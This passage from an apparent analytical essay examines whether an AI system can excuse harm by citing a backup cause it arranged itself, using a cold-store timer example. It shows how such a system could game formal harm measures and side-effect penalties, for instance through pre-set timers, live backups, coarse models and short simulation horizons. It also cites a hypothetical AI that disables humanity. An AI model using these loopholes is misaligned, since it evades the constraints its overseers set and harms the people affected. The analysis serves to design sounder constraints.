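Receivers punished A more harshly than this, giving A about a quarter of the two players' total punishment. Still, the measure predicted punishment better than models based on unequal payoffs or unkind intentions.

Part of the leniency may be fair, because B was free to choose the even division. Another version tested this by letting A delegate to a die that chose the unfair division 40 per cent of the time, as often as B had. When the die chose the unfair division, receivers took 2.98 points from A. That was more than twice what they took when B chose it, but less than the 4.64 they took when A chose it himself. A created about the same risk by delegating to B as to the die, so receivers seem to have punished him less in B's case mainly because they could blame another person. On this evidence, a paid watchman would protect the agent from blame better than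 a timer would.

People can reduce the blame they receive by delegating to someone who has no real choice. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, let dictators delegate to someone who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. By Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, the dictator would bear all the responsibility, because delegating already made an unfair outcome certain. Yet dictators who delegated lost fewer points than those who chose selfishly themselves. Bartling and Fischbacher also describe an experiment by Coffman in which observers could punish only the dictator. They still punished him less if he had taken the recipient's money through an intermediary, so having someone else to punish cannot fully explain the reduced punishment.

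Some evidence points the other way. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott found that receivers punished decision-makers more when a spokesperson announced an unfair decision and there was room to shift the blame. But they attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news, so the result doesn't show that receivers saw through a contrived excuse.

The clearest sign that people discount self-made excuses comes from judgements about promises. In *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016) tested the principle that "ought" implies "can", which says that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle* (2016), 79 people read stories online about someone who failed to keep a promise, for example because of car trouble or because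 he deliberately let a friend down. Most said that someone who could no longer keep his promise still ought to, but only if it was his own fault that he couldn't. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) describe a follow-up with stories in which the person was hardly to blame. Participants' judgements of what he ought to do tracked how much they blamed him, and were not significantly related to whether they thought he could do it.

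Perhaps these participants used "ought" to blame the person for the earlier choice rather than to say what he should do now. Experimenters also disagree about whether ordinary people accept the principle, and Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017) found that they do. The stories closely resemble a contrived defence in one respect, since the person's own earlier choice has left him unable to keep the promise by the last moment. But that choice is a but-for cause of the broken promise, while installing a timer is not a but-for cause of the spoiled stock if the agent would have cut the power anyway. A person can also deliberately let a friend down without planning to plead inability afterwards.

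Observers reject a self-made excuse in the promise stories but largely accept one in the delegation games. This may be because a dictator who delegates gives observers someone else to blame, while a promise-breaker who caused his own inability has nobody to share the fault with.

### Who made the backup?

In most of these experiments the excuse was something other than a backup, and it was often the experimenters who supplied it.

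| Experiment | The excuse | Who created it | Would the harm have happened without the final choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and colleagues, groups of eight | Others may take the money | Experimenters' rule and other participants | Yes, if another member took the money |
| Dana and colleagues, two dictators | The other may be generous | Experimenters' rule | No |
| Dana and colleagues, hidden payoffs | Ignorance | Participant, by not clicking | No |
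| Falk and Szech, chosen risk | Chance | Participant | No |
| Köbis and colleagues, optional delegation | A vague instruction | Participant, through an assigned interface | No |
| Bartling and Fischbacher | Another person's choice, or a die | Participant, by delegating | No |
| Chituc and colleagues | Inability | A character in a story | Yes, because of the character's own earlier choice |

Only the groups of eight had real backup causes, and the experimenters supplied them. The evidence that people show less restraint when a harm doesn't depend on them therefore comes from backups they didn't arrange. In the evidence that people seek excuses, participants did create some excuses themselves, but these were ignorance, chance and delegation. None of these experiments let a participant set up a second sufficient cause of a harm and then asked observers to judge the excuse that the harm would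 have happened anyway.

Such an experiment would be easy to run but hard to interpret. Researchers could give participants in Falk and colleagues' experiment a switch that ensures the mouse is killed whatever they choose next. Anyone who sets it has already shown a willingness to have the mouse killed, so these people might take the money more often than others even if the switch had no effect on their choice. For a fairer comparison, researchers could first ask everyone whether they want to set the switch, then decide at random whose requests to grant.

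## How do existing definitions of harm for AI treat a backup the system made?

People judging an excuse can ask who arranged it, though they often don't. An AI system that is supposed to avoid harm needs a definition of harm it can compute, and the main proposals differ in what they compare the actual outcome with. We can test them by supposing that the agent at the cold store is an AI system with access to the rival's power supply. It installs the timer in the morning and sends a command at noon that cuts the power. It would have sent the command even without the timer. The rival's utility is 1 if the stock survives and 0 if it spoils.

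### Harm compared with a default action

Two treatments can have the same survival rate even though only one of them harms patients. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the rest through an allergic reaction. Both treatments have an 80 per cent survival rate, but half of the people whom treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it. Treatment 2 therefore harms 10 per cent of patients, while treatment 1 harms none.

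To capture this difference, Richens and colleagues define the harm an action does to a person as

harm = max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

U(actual) is the person's actual utility, and U(default) is what their utility would have been if the system had taken some default action instead. Where chance plays a part, we take the average. A harm-averse system maximises utility minus λ times the harm, where λ is the weight it gives to avoiding harm. Under mild assumptions, an objective based only on outcomes provably cannot replace this one. For any such objective, some change in the environment would make a needlessly harmful policy optimal, even if the system retrained afterwards.

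The default doesn't have to be doing nothing. It might be a placebo, or the treatment that clinical guidelines require. If Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, she hasn't harmed him, because by default he gets no clubs. If she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for them, the default is that she hands them over, and she harms him by keeping them. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever uses the measure. At the cold store, the whole verdict depends on it:

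| What we judge | Default | Stock under the default | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cut at noon | Leave the switch alone, with the timer still armed | Spoils | 0 |
| The cut at noon | Disarm the timer and leave the switch alone | Survives | 1 |
| Installing the timer | Don't install it, but cut the power at noon as planned | Spoils | 0 |
| Both acts together | Do neither | Survives | 1 |
| Both acts together | Install the timer and do nothing more | Spoils | 0 |

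A system that judges its options at noon will get the result in the first row unless someone has specified a different default. The definition treats everything the act does not influence as context and holds it fixed in the comparison. By noon, that context includes the timer, just as it includes the weather. Raising λ does not help, because λ multiplies a harm of 0.

Richens and colleagues also suggest how to apply the measure to a series of decisions. At each step, the system compares the reward from its action with the reward it would have received from the default action in the same state. Suppose the default is to do nothing and the reward is the rival's benefit during that step. In the morning, the stock is unspoiled whether or not the system installs the timer, so the harm is 0. At noon, the stock spoils whether or not the system cuts the power, so the harm is also 0. The total harm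 is therefore 0, even though the system ruined the stock.

Their example of such a series is a program that adjusts a patient's depression treatment over time. The default in that case is a standard course of treatment, which doctors set regardless of what the program has done. The problem arises when the default is inaction in a situation the system has already changed.

### Harm along some causal paths

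Richens and colleagues have a second, path-specific measure for cases of preemption. Suppose Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice had not. Alice's theft does no harm compared with what would have happened otherwise. The path-specific measure instead follows the effects of changing Alice's act along only some causal paths and leaves the rest of the world as it actually was. If we exclude the path that runs from Alice through Eve, Eve stays inactive in the comparison, as she was in reality, so Bob keeps his clubs and the harm is 1.

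The timer has the same structure. If we exclude the path from the cut (A) to the timer's firing (B), the timer stays idle in the comparison and the stock survives, so the cut has a harm of 1. Adding more timers doesn't change this value, and neither does a storm that would have brought down the line if the power had still been on.

A live backup gets a different result because no path leads from the cut to the second device, so there is nothing to exclude. In the comparison, the device still runs and the stock spoils, so the cut has a harm of 0. Installing the device also scores 0, because the cut happens anyway. A system could therefore score 0 for both acts on the path-specific measure just by making its backup live, unless we judge the acts together.

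Someone must also decide when to use this measure, because Richens and colleagues show that the causal model doesn't determine it. In one of their cases, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The two cases have equivalent causal models, but most people would say that Alice harms Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues therefore use the path-specific measure for the theft. They use the ordinary measure for the shooting because Alice fired in order to prevent the torture.

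Neither calculation depends on who put Bob in danger. Suppose our system has set a device to flood the rival's whole building at noon unless the power is off. The rival's utility is 1 if nothing happens, 0.5 if only the stock is lost, and 0 if the building floods. The system then cuts the power, and only the stock is lost. The cut has a benefit of 0.5 and no harm on the ordinary measure, but a harm of 0.5 on the path-specific measure. The system could truthfully say that it cut the power to prevent the flood, and that is the kind of reason that led Richens and colleagues to choose the ordinary measure for Alice's shot.

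### Harm as the cause of a bad outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that choosing the paths gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result. They replace but-for dependence with actual causation, using the 2015 version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, which lets us hold other facts at their actual values. They also replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome counts as bad. On their definition, an act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

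1. The person's utility in the actual outcome is below the default.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

An act that meets both conditions *strictly* harms the person if the alternative would not in fact have left them worse off.

Let the default utility at the cold store be 1, the value of sound stock. The rival ended up with 0, so the first condition holds. The cut counts as a cause when the idle timer is held fixed, so the second condition holds too. The cut therefore harmed the rival, and strictly harmed it, because leaving the switch alone would have been no worse. This definition doesn't require anyone to choose a default action or a set of paths. It gives the same result for a backup the system found rather than made. In one of the paper's examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to attack, and the drone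 counts as harming the refugees even though the rebels would have killed them all.

With a live backup, only the two acts together count as a cause, so together they harmed the rival. This improves on the path-specific measure, but only if the system checks combinations of its own acts, not just its next one.

Whether the cut counts as harmful in the timer case depends on including a separate variable, B, for whether the timer fired. Beckers and colleagues show why such variables are needed with a case where Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. If the model records only the heart attack, the cannonball and the death, the heart attack does not count as harmful, because he would have died anyway. So they add one variable for his dying of the heart attack and another for the cannonball killing him. At the cold store, leaving out B reduces the model to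 S = A or T, the equation for a live backup. The model then has no variable for the timer's not firing that we can hold fixed, so the cut does not count as harmful by itself. An AI system that builds its own model of the store could reach this result just by using a less detailed model.

The default utility could also take the agent's own arrangements into account, because Beckers and colleagues allow it to vary with the context and expect reasonable people to disagree about it. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but perhaps not in Europe. In another of their examples, Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast-moving river and breaks her arm. Veronica has harmed Betty if the default is the utility of being rescued unhurt, but not if it is the utility of drowning. Beckers and colleagues think the second default is quite defensible, since getting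 out alive was presumably all that mattered to Betty.

That is reasonable if Veronica was passing by, but much less so if she had pushed Betty in. One could defend the system at the cold store in the same way, by saying that once the timer on the supply was armed, the rival could expect nothing better than spoiled stock at noon. The default would then be 0, and the first condition would fail because the rival's utility is not below 0. To block this argument, whoever sets the default has to ignore what the system did to the rival's prospects, which the definition does not require.

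Strict harm depends on the list of alternatives as well. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead and swerves into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Its designers assumed that a driver needs ten seconds to react, and the crash was eight seconds away. If the car could only swerve or carry on, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, since hitting the stationary car would have injured him more. Bob says he could have avoided both the fence and the stationary car if the car had alerted him. If we add alerting Bob to the list of alternatives and believe him, the car strictly harmed him.

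The system with the flooding device is in the same position as the car. Cutting the power harms the rival, but it counts as strict harm only if the system could have disarmed the device. If the system had welded the casing shut beforehand, it could say that it chose the lesser harm. Beckers and colleagues accept that someone who causes harm without strict harm can sensibly argue that the act was justified, but they do not ask how the better alternative became unavailable.

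Richens and colleagues reply with a counterexample that bears directly on backups the system made. A soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. The first will shoot him if his officer tries to rescue him, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. According to Richens and colleagues, the causal definition implies that the officer harmed him, because we can hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot and imagine a rescue in which the soldier survives. They find this plainly wrong, since the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

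They object to holding a backup at its actual value of not operating, the same step that gave the right answer for the timer. But suppose the officer had posted the first sniper himself so that he could later say a rescue was hopeless. Counting him among those who harmed the soldier no longer seems like a mistake. The equations are the same in both versions, so any definition based only on the equations must classify the two officers the same way.

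### Can an observer infer the harm from outside?

So far we have assumed that someone knows how the cold store works. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an outsider could learn about a system's beliefs by watching its decisions and their results. They assume that the system behaves as though it had an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the outsider observes the system. Even then, the outsider can only narrow down how much harm, as Richens and colleagues define it, the system expects a decision to do.

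With either of the two treatments, an observer sees that half of untreated patients survive and 80 per cent of treated patients do. The harm is the share of patients who would have lived without treatment but die with it. It can't exceed the 20 per cent who die with treatment, and it could be zero. Treatment 1 harms nobody and treatment 2 harms 10 per cent, so the observer can't tell the two apart from survival rates alone and would also need to know why patients die.

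A perfect backup removes this uncertainty but does not improve the verdict. With a reliable timer in place, the stock always spoils, whether or not the system cuts the power, so the share of days on which the cut spoils stock that would otherwise have survived is exactly 0. If the observer instead compares the cut with days when the system did nothing at all, the stock always survives on those days and never after the cut, so the harm is exactly 1. Better data would not help, because the answer depends entirely on which days we use for comparison.

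Bellot and colleagues also derive limits for a second measure, which they offer as a version of the causal account. It is the probability that the other decision would have caused harm, given that the system chose the baseline decision and no harm followed. Unlike the test that Beckers and colleagues use, it holds no facts fixed. Suppose the backup is a timer that works on 90 per cent of days. On the remaining days, leaving the switch alone saves the stock and cutting the power would certainly have spoiled it, so the measure is 1. It stays at 1 if the system adds further unreliable timers. But if the timer never fails, the stock never survives when the system leaves the switch alone, so the measure involves dividing by zero and is undefined.

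The choice of comparison also matters for predicting what the system will do. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system knows that part of its environment has changed, but nobody has specified how, an observer cannot use its past behaviour to rule out any decision. More data about the new environment can narrow the possibilities. Records from before the system had a timer may therefore be of little use for predicting what it will do once it has one.

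### Penalties for side effects

Designers have also tried to discourage harm without defining it, by penalising a system for changes that its task doesn't require. For example, a robot told to carry a box across a room should not break a vase on the way. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) measures such changes by which situations can still be reached. Once the vase is broken, the robot can no longer reach a situation in which it is intact. The penalty is calculated by comparing the current situation with a baseline, which raises the same problem of what to substitute for the system's acts.

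There are three natural baselines. For simplicity, suppose the penalty depends only on the stock and is 1 if the stock has spoiled but is sound in the baseline.

The first baseline is the world in which the system never acted. In the morning, the stock is unspoiled in both worlds, so the penalty for installing the timer is 0. At noon, the stock has spoiled in the actual world but not in the baseline, so the penalty is 1.

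The second is the world in which the system does nothing at the current step, given everything it has done before. In the morning, the stock is sound whether the system installs the timer or does nothing, so the penalty is 0. At noon, the timer fires if the system does nothing, so the stock spoils either way and the penalty is again 0. The step-by-step measure of harm above gives the same result for the same reason.

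The third baseline also has the system do nothing at the present step, but we simulate both futures before comparing them. In the morning simulations, if the system installs the timer and then does nothing more, the timer fires at noon and the stock spoils. If the system does nothing, the stock survives. The penalty for installing the timer is therefore 1, and the system incurs it several hours before any damage. When we run the simulations again at noon, the stock spoils in both, so the cut adds no penalty.

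| Baseline | Penalty for installing the timer | Penalty for the cut at noon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system never acted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The system does nothing at this step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with the future simulated | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first and third totals agree because the third baseline splits the first baseline's comparison into two steps. Let R₀ be 1 if the stock would spoil without any act by the system, and 0 if it would survive. Define R₁ the same way for the case where the system stops after installing the timer, and R₂ for the case where it goes on to make the cut. Doing nothing at noon is the same as stopping after the timer, so the third baseline's two charges are R₁ − R₀ and R₂ − R₁. They add up to R₂ − R₀, the first baseline's comparison. Here that is (1 − 0) + (1 − 1) = 1. A second timer would not change any later value, so it would add 0 to the total.

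If a storm is due at noon, R₀ is 1 and every charge is 0 on all three baselines. In this respect, the first and third baselines behave like the plan-level test, which a found backup also defeats.

The first and third baselines differ if the system has done some good. Suppose the rival's cooling unit is about to fail and the system's task is to repair it. On the first baseline, the system can repair the unit, collect its reward and then ruin the stock without a penalty, because the stock would have spoiled without the system. The third baseline gives a penalty of 1 for ruining the stock, because the stock would have survived if the system had stopped after the repair. This works only if the system gets no credit for the repair, since the credit would cancel the penalty.

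The third baseline also handles a system that has no device but plans to come back and prop the doors open. The simulation assumes that the system does nothing more, so the system never comes back, and the stock survives unless it cuts the power, which makes the penalty for the cut 1. This is the possibilist's answer to Professor Procrastinate. If the system pays the night watchman instead, the simulation has to predict how he will respond to the money, which is much harder than predicting a timer.

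Simulating the future works only if the simulation runs far enough ahead. If it covers a week and the system sets its timer for next month, both simulated futures look the same on the day of installation. When the timer goes off, the stock spoils in both futures, so the system isn't penalized at either point. A system that knew how far the simulation ran could set the timer for a later date.

The third baseline can also be too strict. Suppose an engineer asks the system to switch off the cooling for twenty minutes of maintenance. If the system did nothing after switching it off, the stock would spoil, so this action gets a penalty of 1 even though the system intends to turn the cooling back on. We assume the system does nothing more so that it can't use its future wrongs as an excuse, but this assumption also ignores what the system would do later to prevent harm.

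Both problems are worse when a system is driving a car on a winding road, because doing nothing at the wheel leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a system compared with inaction at each step is not penalized for side effects that inaction would also have caused. While driving, it could therefore do any damage that the crash would have done. If we instead simulate the future from the moment it pulls out, it is penalized for a crash it intends to avoid. They suggest that following the road might be a better baseline, but say that such a baseline is hard to define without reference to the task. By starting to drive, the system has created a backup without planning to, since the car would crash if it stopped steering.

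### What developers tell their models

AI companies also give their models principles in ordinary language, which leave more to judgement than any of these formulas. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 gives weight to counterfactual impact. When a request might lead to harm, Claude is meant to consider, among other things, how much its help adds to what is freely available and whether it would be a distant cause or a direct contributor. The constitution also sets a higher standard for harm that Claude does directly than for harm that comes about through someone else's free choice, so the low counterfactual impact of the cut at noon would do little to excuse it. The few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on attacking critical infrastructure, concern conduct, so a backup would be irrelevant to them. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, relies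 more on the type of content, for example by ruling out detailed, actionable instructions for illicit activities. It also requires models that act for users to control the side effects of their actions. Neither text, in those editions, addresses who made the alternative available. This doesn't matter when the information was already in a library book, but a model that had posted dangerous instructions on a public website could later accurately describe them as freely available.

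## How could a harm constraint make manufactured redundancy no excuse?

A harm constraint can be written in at least four ways that stop a system from excusing a harm by citing a backup it created. Two are based on published work, and the other two are proposed here.

| Rule | What it requires of the system | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-policy rule | Follow no course of conduct that leaves someone worse off than a harmless course would | Published in outline: Richens and colleagues allow a default policy, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow blame for strategies |
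| Origin rule | When working out what would have happened anyway, leave out every backup that descends from its own choices | Constructed here, from the principle in *Bolitho* |
| No-backup rule | Never create a backup cause of a harm | Constructed here, on the model of Hruschka's secondary duty |
| Actual-cause rule | Do nothing that is an actual cause of a harm, whatever else would have caused it | Published: the definitions of Beckers and colleagues and of Beckers |

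### Judging the whole policy

The whole-policy rule instructs the system to apply the plan-level test. The system compares everything it has done and plans to do with a harmless course of action, such as leaving the rival's power supply alone, so it may not install the timer and cut the power.

It is easy to write a rule that only looks like this one. *Bounded Morality* (2026), which treats moral reasoning as a form of computation, models rule-based ethics as a hard barrier. A plan that satisfies the rules gets the sum of its expected benefits as its score, and any other plan gets minus infinity. The admissible plans are those that satisfy the constraints at every moment from the start to the horizon H:

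admissible plans = {constraints hold at time 0} ∩ {constraints hold at time 1} ∩ ... ∩ {constraints hold at time H}

If the constraint is a but-for test applied at each moment, it permits installing the timer in the morning and making the cut at noon, so it permits the whole plan. To rule the plan out, the constraint has to apply to the plan's total effect.

The same mistake would undermine a design that *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) suggests for training systems with absolute prohibitions. One module looks for the most rewarding act, and a second vetoes any act that carries too great a risk of breaching a duty. Barrington expects the first module to learn what the second will veto. If the second applies a but-for test to one act at a time, the first could learn to install a timer before proposing to cut the power.

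A rule against a policy also doesn't settle which of the policy's acts the system must refuse. Finkelstein and Katz observe that the parts of a whole seldom share its features, since the molecules of a blue object are not blue. If the system refuses only to cut the power by hand, the timer it installed will cut it, and if it refuses only to install the timer, it will still cut the power by hand. The rule must therefore bar both acts and require the system to disarm any device it has already set.

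Judging policies can even excuse harms. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses software to look for tumours in brain scans. The software is more accurate than human doctors overall but sometimes misses a tumour that a surgeon could have removed. When a patient dies after such a miss, the hospital might argue that using the software was the best policy, and that the family may compare the death only with what could have happened under that policy. The same argument could be made for a system that had protected nine cold stores and ruined a tenth. Anyone applying the whole-policy rule must therefore calculate the harm to each person separately, without subtracting what other people gained.

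The rule also should not tell a system to minimise the harm it does over its lifetime. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, notes that several philosophers think an agent should break a duty now if that will prevent it from breaking the duty more often later. In his most extreme example, an AI believes that creating people wrongs them. It expects humans to use it to create enormous numbers of people, so it exterminates or disables humanity first. Similarly, a system that expected to ruin two stocks tomorrow could claim credit for ruining one today if that prevented the other two losses. Its action should be compared with the best course open to it, which is to ruin none.

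### Tracing where each backup came from

The origin rule keeps the but-for question but changes the situation in which we ask it. Given a proposed act and a harm, the procedure has three steps:

1. **Trace origins.** List everything that would bring about the harm if the system did not act, and follow each item back through its causes. Mark every item that descends from the system's own choices, including its planned later acts and anything done by helpers it started, such as copies of itself, other programs or people it paid.
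2. **Restore.** Remove all the marked items together, and put back whatever would have existed without the system's choices. Put back any protection that the system removed, but keep any protection that it added.
3. **Recompute.** Compare the harm if the system acts with the harm in the restored situation. Attribute the difference to the system.

At the cold store, the procedure gives these results for the cut at noon:

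| What stands behind the cut | What remains after restoring | Stock without the cut | Harm attributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A timer | Nothing | Survives | 1 |
| A live second device | Nothing | Survives | 1 |
| A watchman whom the system paid | An unpaid watchman, who does nothing | Survives | 1 |
| The system's plan to return and prop the doors open | Closed doors | Survives | 1 |
| A timer, after the system repaired a failing cooling unit | The repaired unit | Survives | 1 |
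| A storm | The storm | Spoils | 0 |
| A timer and a storm | The storm | Spoils | 0 |

The second step keeps protections in place so that a system cannot repair a store and then ruin it without penalty, as it could under one of the side-effect baselines.

We can also run the procedure in the morning, when the system is about to install the timer. The backup is then the system's own plan to cut the power at noon. With that plan removed, the stock survives unless the system installs the timer, so installing it has a harm of 1. A prohibition can forbid both acts. A penalty would count the same loss twice, so a designer who uses penalties should penalize each act only for the harm it adds to what has already been penalized.

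We have to remove all the marked items at once. Otherwise, the system could start a program that installs a second timer whenever the first is missing, and removing the first would only bring in the second. The procedure still allows some substitutes. Suppose another contractor would have installed the same timer if the system had turned down the job. We remove the system's timer in the second step, but we then have to add the other contractor's. The system can therefore use Viktor Bout's excuse, but not if it recruited the replacement itself.

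Copies of the system make it unclear whose choices count. D'Alessandro considers whether an AI would feel responsible for what its later versions and duplicates do. He compares a slightly modified successor to the person who wakes up after brain surgery. The case of a duplicate is harder, but even if it is a separate being, the original might answer for it as a parent answers for a child, because it allowed people to create the duplicate and foresaw how they would use it. The origin rule doesn't need to settle whether the original answers for what a copy does, since it depends only on who started the copy. But if an operator starts two copies of the same model and both cut the power at noon, neither copy exists because of the other's choices, so under this rule each is a found backup for the other. The whole-policy rule handles this case better, as long as we treat both copies as carrying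 out one policy.

### A threat that was already 60 per cent likely

A backup can be partly found and partly made. Suppose that a damaged power line has a 60 per cent chance of coming down in the wind at noon, which would ruin the stock. The system loosens the line until it is certain to come down, and then cuts the power by hand at noon. There are three ways to calculate the harm:

- If we leave the line as it was just before the cut, the harm is 1 − 1 = 0.
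- If we remove the threat from the line altogether, the harm is 1 − 0 = 1.
- If we restore the threat to 60 per cent, the harm is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

The origin rule gives the last answer, because the system did not create the original damage. The formula Richens and colleagues use for expected harm gives the same answer, provided the default is neither to loosen the line nor to cut the power. Under that default, the stock would have survived with probability 0.4. It is certain to spoil after the cut, so the expected harm is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

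This figure averages over what the wind might have done. If instruments later show that the noon gust would have brought down the line in its original condition, the system made no difference to the stock. If they show that it would have held, the system caused the whole loss. So 0.4 is the right figure for a system deciding beforehand, but an investigator with a wind reading should use that instead.

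A partial score causes trouble when a constraint ignores small risks. Barrington thinks a constraint must ignore some risks, because a system that refused every risk of killing someone could not drive to the supermarket. He proposes rounding the expected weight of a duty violation to the nearest multiple of some number n. Suppose ruining the stock has a weight of 1. If n is 1, the 0.4 rounds to 0 and the constraint no longer prevents the cut. If n is 0.5, it rounds to 0.5 and the constraint still applies. A system looking for an excuse could also choose a stock that already had a 95 per cent chance of spoiling, because ruining it would add only 0.05.

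Barrington noticed a related trick, in which an agent splits a forbidden killing into a series of acts that each carry a small enough risk to be permissible. He suggests rounding more finely once an agent has taken some of the risk. Under the origin rule, the risks add up without any special provision. Suppose that the rule permits an attributed risk of up to 0.05, and that the system loosens the line in ten turns of a bolt, each of which adds 0.04. Every turn would be within the limit if it were compared with the line as it was a moment earlier. But the rule compares it with the line as the system found it, so the second turn brings the total to 0.08 and is forbidden.

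### Forbidding the backup itself

The no-backup rule applies earlier than the others. It forbids the system from setting up anything that would cause the harm if the system did not. Installing the timer breaks the rule whatever the system does at noon, so nobody has to work out whether the timer made a difference.

The no-backup rule doesn't cover a backup that already exists. A system that has broken the rule once, or has taken over a site where an earlier version left a timer, can cut the power without creating another backup. If the only other constraint is a but-for rule, the cut is permitted. The no-backup rule therefore works only alongside a rule that covers the cut itself.

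### Forbidding every actual cause

The actual-cause rule does not depend on what would otherwise have happened, so a backup cannot affect the answer. Beckers suggests that a natural use for a formal definition of responsibility is to require an AI system to try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes. He adds that his definition could easily incorporate the account of harm he developed with Chockler and Halpern. Whoever writes the rule still has to choose a test of causation. If the system acts only because a live backup is in place, Halpern's test does not count the cut as a cause, whereas NESS and CNESS do.

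The main problem is overbreadth. D'Alessandro points out that every action influences a great many later events, and that some of those events will be harmful. A system that could never contribute to any harm might not be able to do anything. He discusses an argument by Mogensen and MacAskill that takes this to its limit. Everyday acts slightly change when children are conceived, and therefore which people exist. Anyone who performs such an act is a partial cause of everything those people suffer and of all the harm they do. If causing harm is much worse than failing to do good, the safest course is to do as little as possible. (Mogensen and MacAskill use the argument to put pressure on deontologists, not because they think it sound.)

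A but-for rule faces this problem too, but the actual-cause rule also covers all the harms that would have happened without the system. In practice, the actual-cause rule would have to cover a limited list of foreseeable harms, with some threshold for risk.

### Five hard cases

The table shows how each rule, read literally, treats five difficult cases. For the whole-policy rule, the harmless course is doing nothing from the start.

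| Case | Whole-policy rule | Origin rule | No-backup rule | Actual-cause rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the power just as a storm would have done | Permits | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Exploiting a backup that the system made innocently | Forbids | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
| Fitting a spare safety breaker and letting it trip | Permits | Permits | Forbids fitting it | Forbids the trip |
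| Cutting the power to stop a flood the system arranged | Counts a harm of 0.5 | Counts a harm of 0.5 | Permits | Forbids |
| Cutting the power when a timer of unknown origin is armed | No answer | No answer | Permits | Forbids |

When the agent finds a threat rather than creating it, only the actual-cause rule matches how courts rule: they hold someone liable for destroying property that another cause was about to destroy. But suppose that cutting the power to the store lets a nearby hospital stay open during the storm. The actual-cause rule forbids the cut, even though the rival loses nothing it would have kept. The other three rules permit it, but they also permit a system to cut the power out of spite. To allow the cut for the hospital but forbid the spiteful one, a drafter could let a found threat help justify causing harm without treating it as evidence that there was no harm.

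**An innocent backup exploited later.** Suppose the rival once asked the system to schedule a shutdown at noon so that staff could defrost the empty store. The rival later postponed the defrosting and filled the store, but forgot about the shutdown. The system notices, says nothing, and cuts the power itself at noon. It did nothing wrong when it scheduled the shutdown, so it did not breach the no-backup rule. The origin rule depends on where the shutdown came from, not on why the system scheduled it, so it excludes the shutdown and attributes the whole loss to the system. A complete rule should also require the system to cancel the shutdown or warn the rival, since letting the shutdown run would do the same damage.

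**Ordinary safety redundancy.** A system fits two circuit breakers to the cold store. If the wiring develops a fault, either breaker will cut the power and prevent a fire, though the stock will spoil. The spare breaker is a backup cause of spoilage, so the no-backup rule forbids it unless we add a condition about purpose. The origin rule doesn't need that condition. When a real fault occurs, we remove both breakers from the comparison, the store burns down with the stock inside, and the system has done no harm. If a breaker trips without a fault, the stock would have survived without the breakers, so the harm is 1. The actual-cause rule can reach the same results if it forbids only what Beckers and colleagues call strict harm, because without the breaker a real fault would have left the rival worse off.

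Suppose nobody can now disarm the device that the system set to flood the rival's building at noon unless the power is off. As before, the rival's utility is 0.5 if it loses only the stock and 0 if the building floods. At this stage, the system plainly ought to cut the power, causing the lesser harm to avert the danger it created. A rule that forbids causing harm but does not cover inaction would require the system to let the building flood, while a rule that covers both would leave it no permitted option.

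*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes filtering a system's actions through constraints before the system weighs its preferences, and notes that the filter may rule out every action. D'Alessandro objects that if a constraint only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden by their risk, it gives a system no reason to choose the less harmful of two forbidden acts. An AI forced to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction must choose the thousand deaths. A system that follows Barrington's model can make that choice, because it first minimises the rounded weight of its violations and only then considers other values.

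What the system should do at noon is a separate question from what we should hold against it. At noon, it should treat the flood as a real danger and choose the least harmful option, which is to cut the power. To attribute harm, we apply the origin rule and ask what would have happened without the device. The rival would have had 1 but ends up with 0.5, so the system is responsible for a harm of 0.5. Robinson separates the two questions in a similar way when discussing the man who burns a farm as a firebreak.

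The system gains nothing by setting the flooding device, because cutting the power without it would also count as a harm of 0.5. If we left the device in the comparison, the cut would count as a benefit of 0.5, and a system that earned credit for benefits could gain by creating dangers and then averting them. But a hard constraint imposes no penalty afterwards, so it also has to forbid setting the device.

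The flood example also applies to systems that can set a constraint aside. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) argues that ethical behaviour is more than obeying safety constraints, and describes an agent that could learn higher-priority reasons for overriding some of them. Such an agent might learn to override a constraint to prevent a flood, but it would also have to learn that creating a danger in order to use the override is itself a violation.

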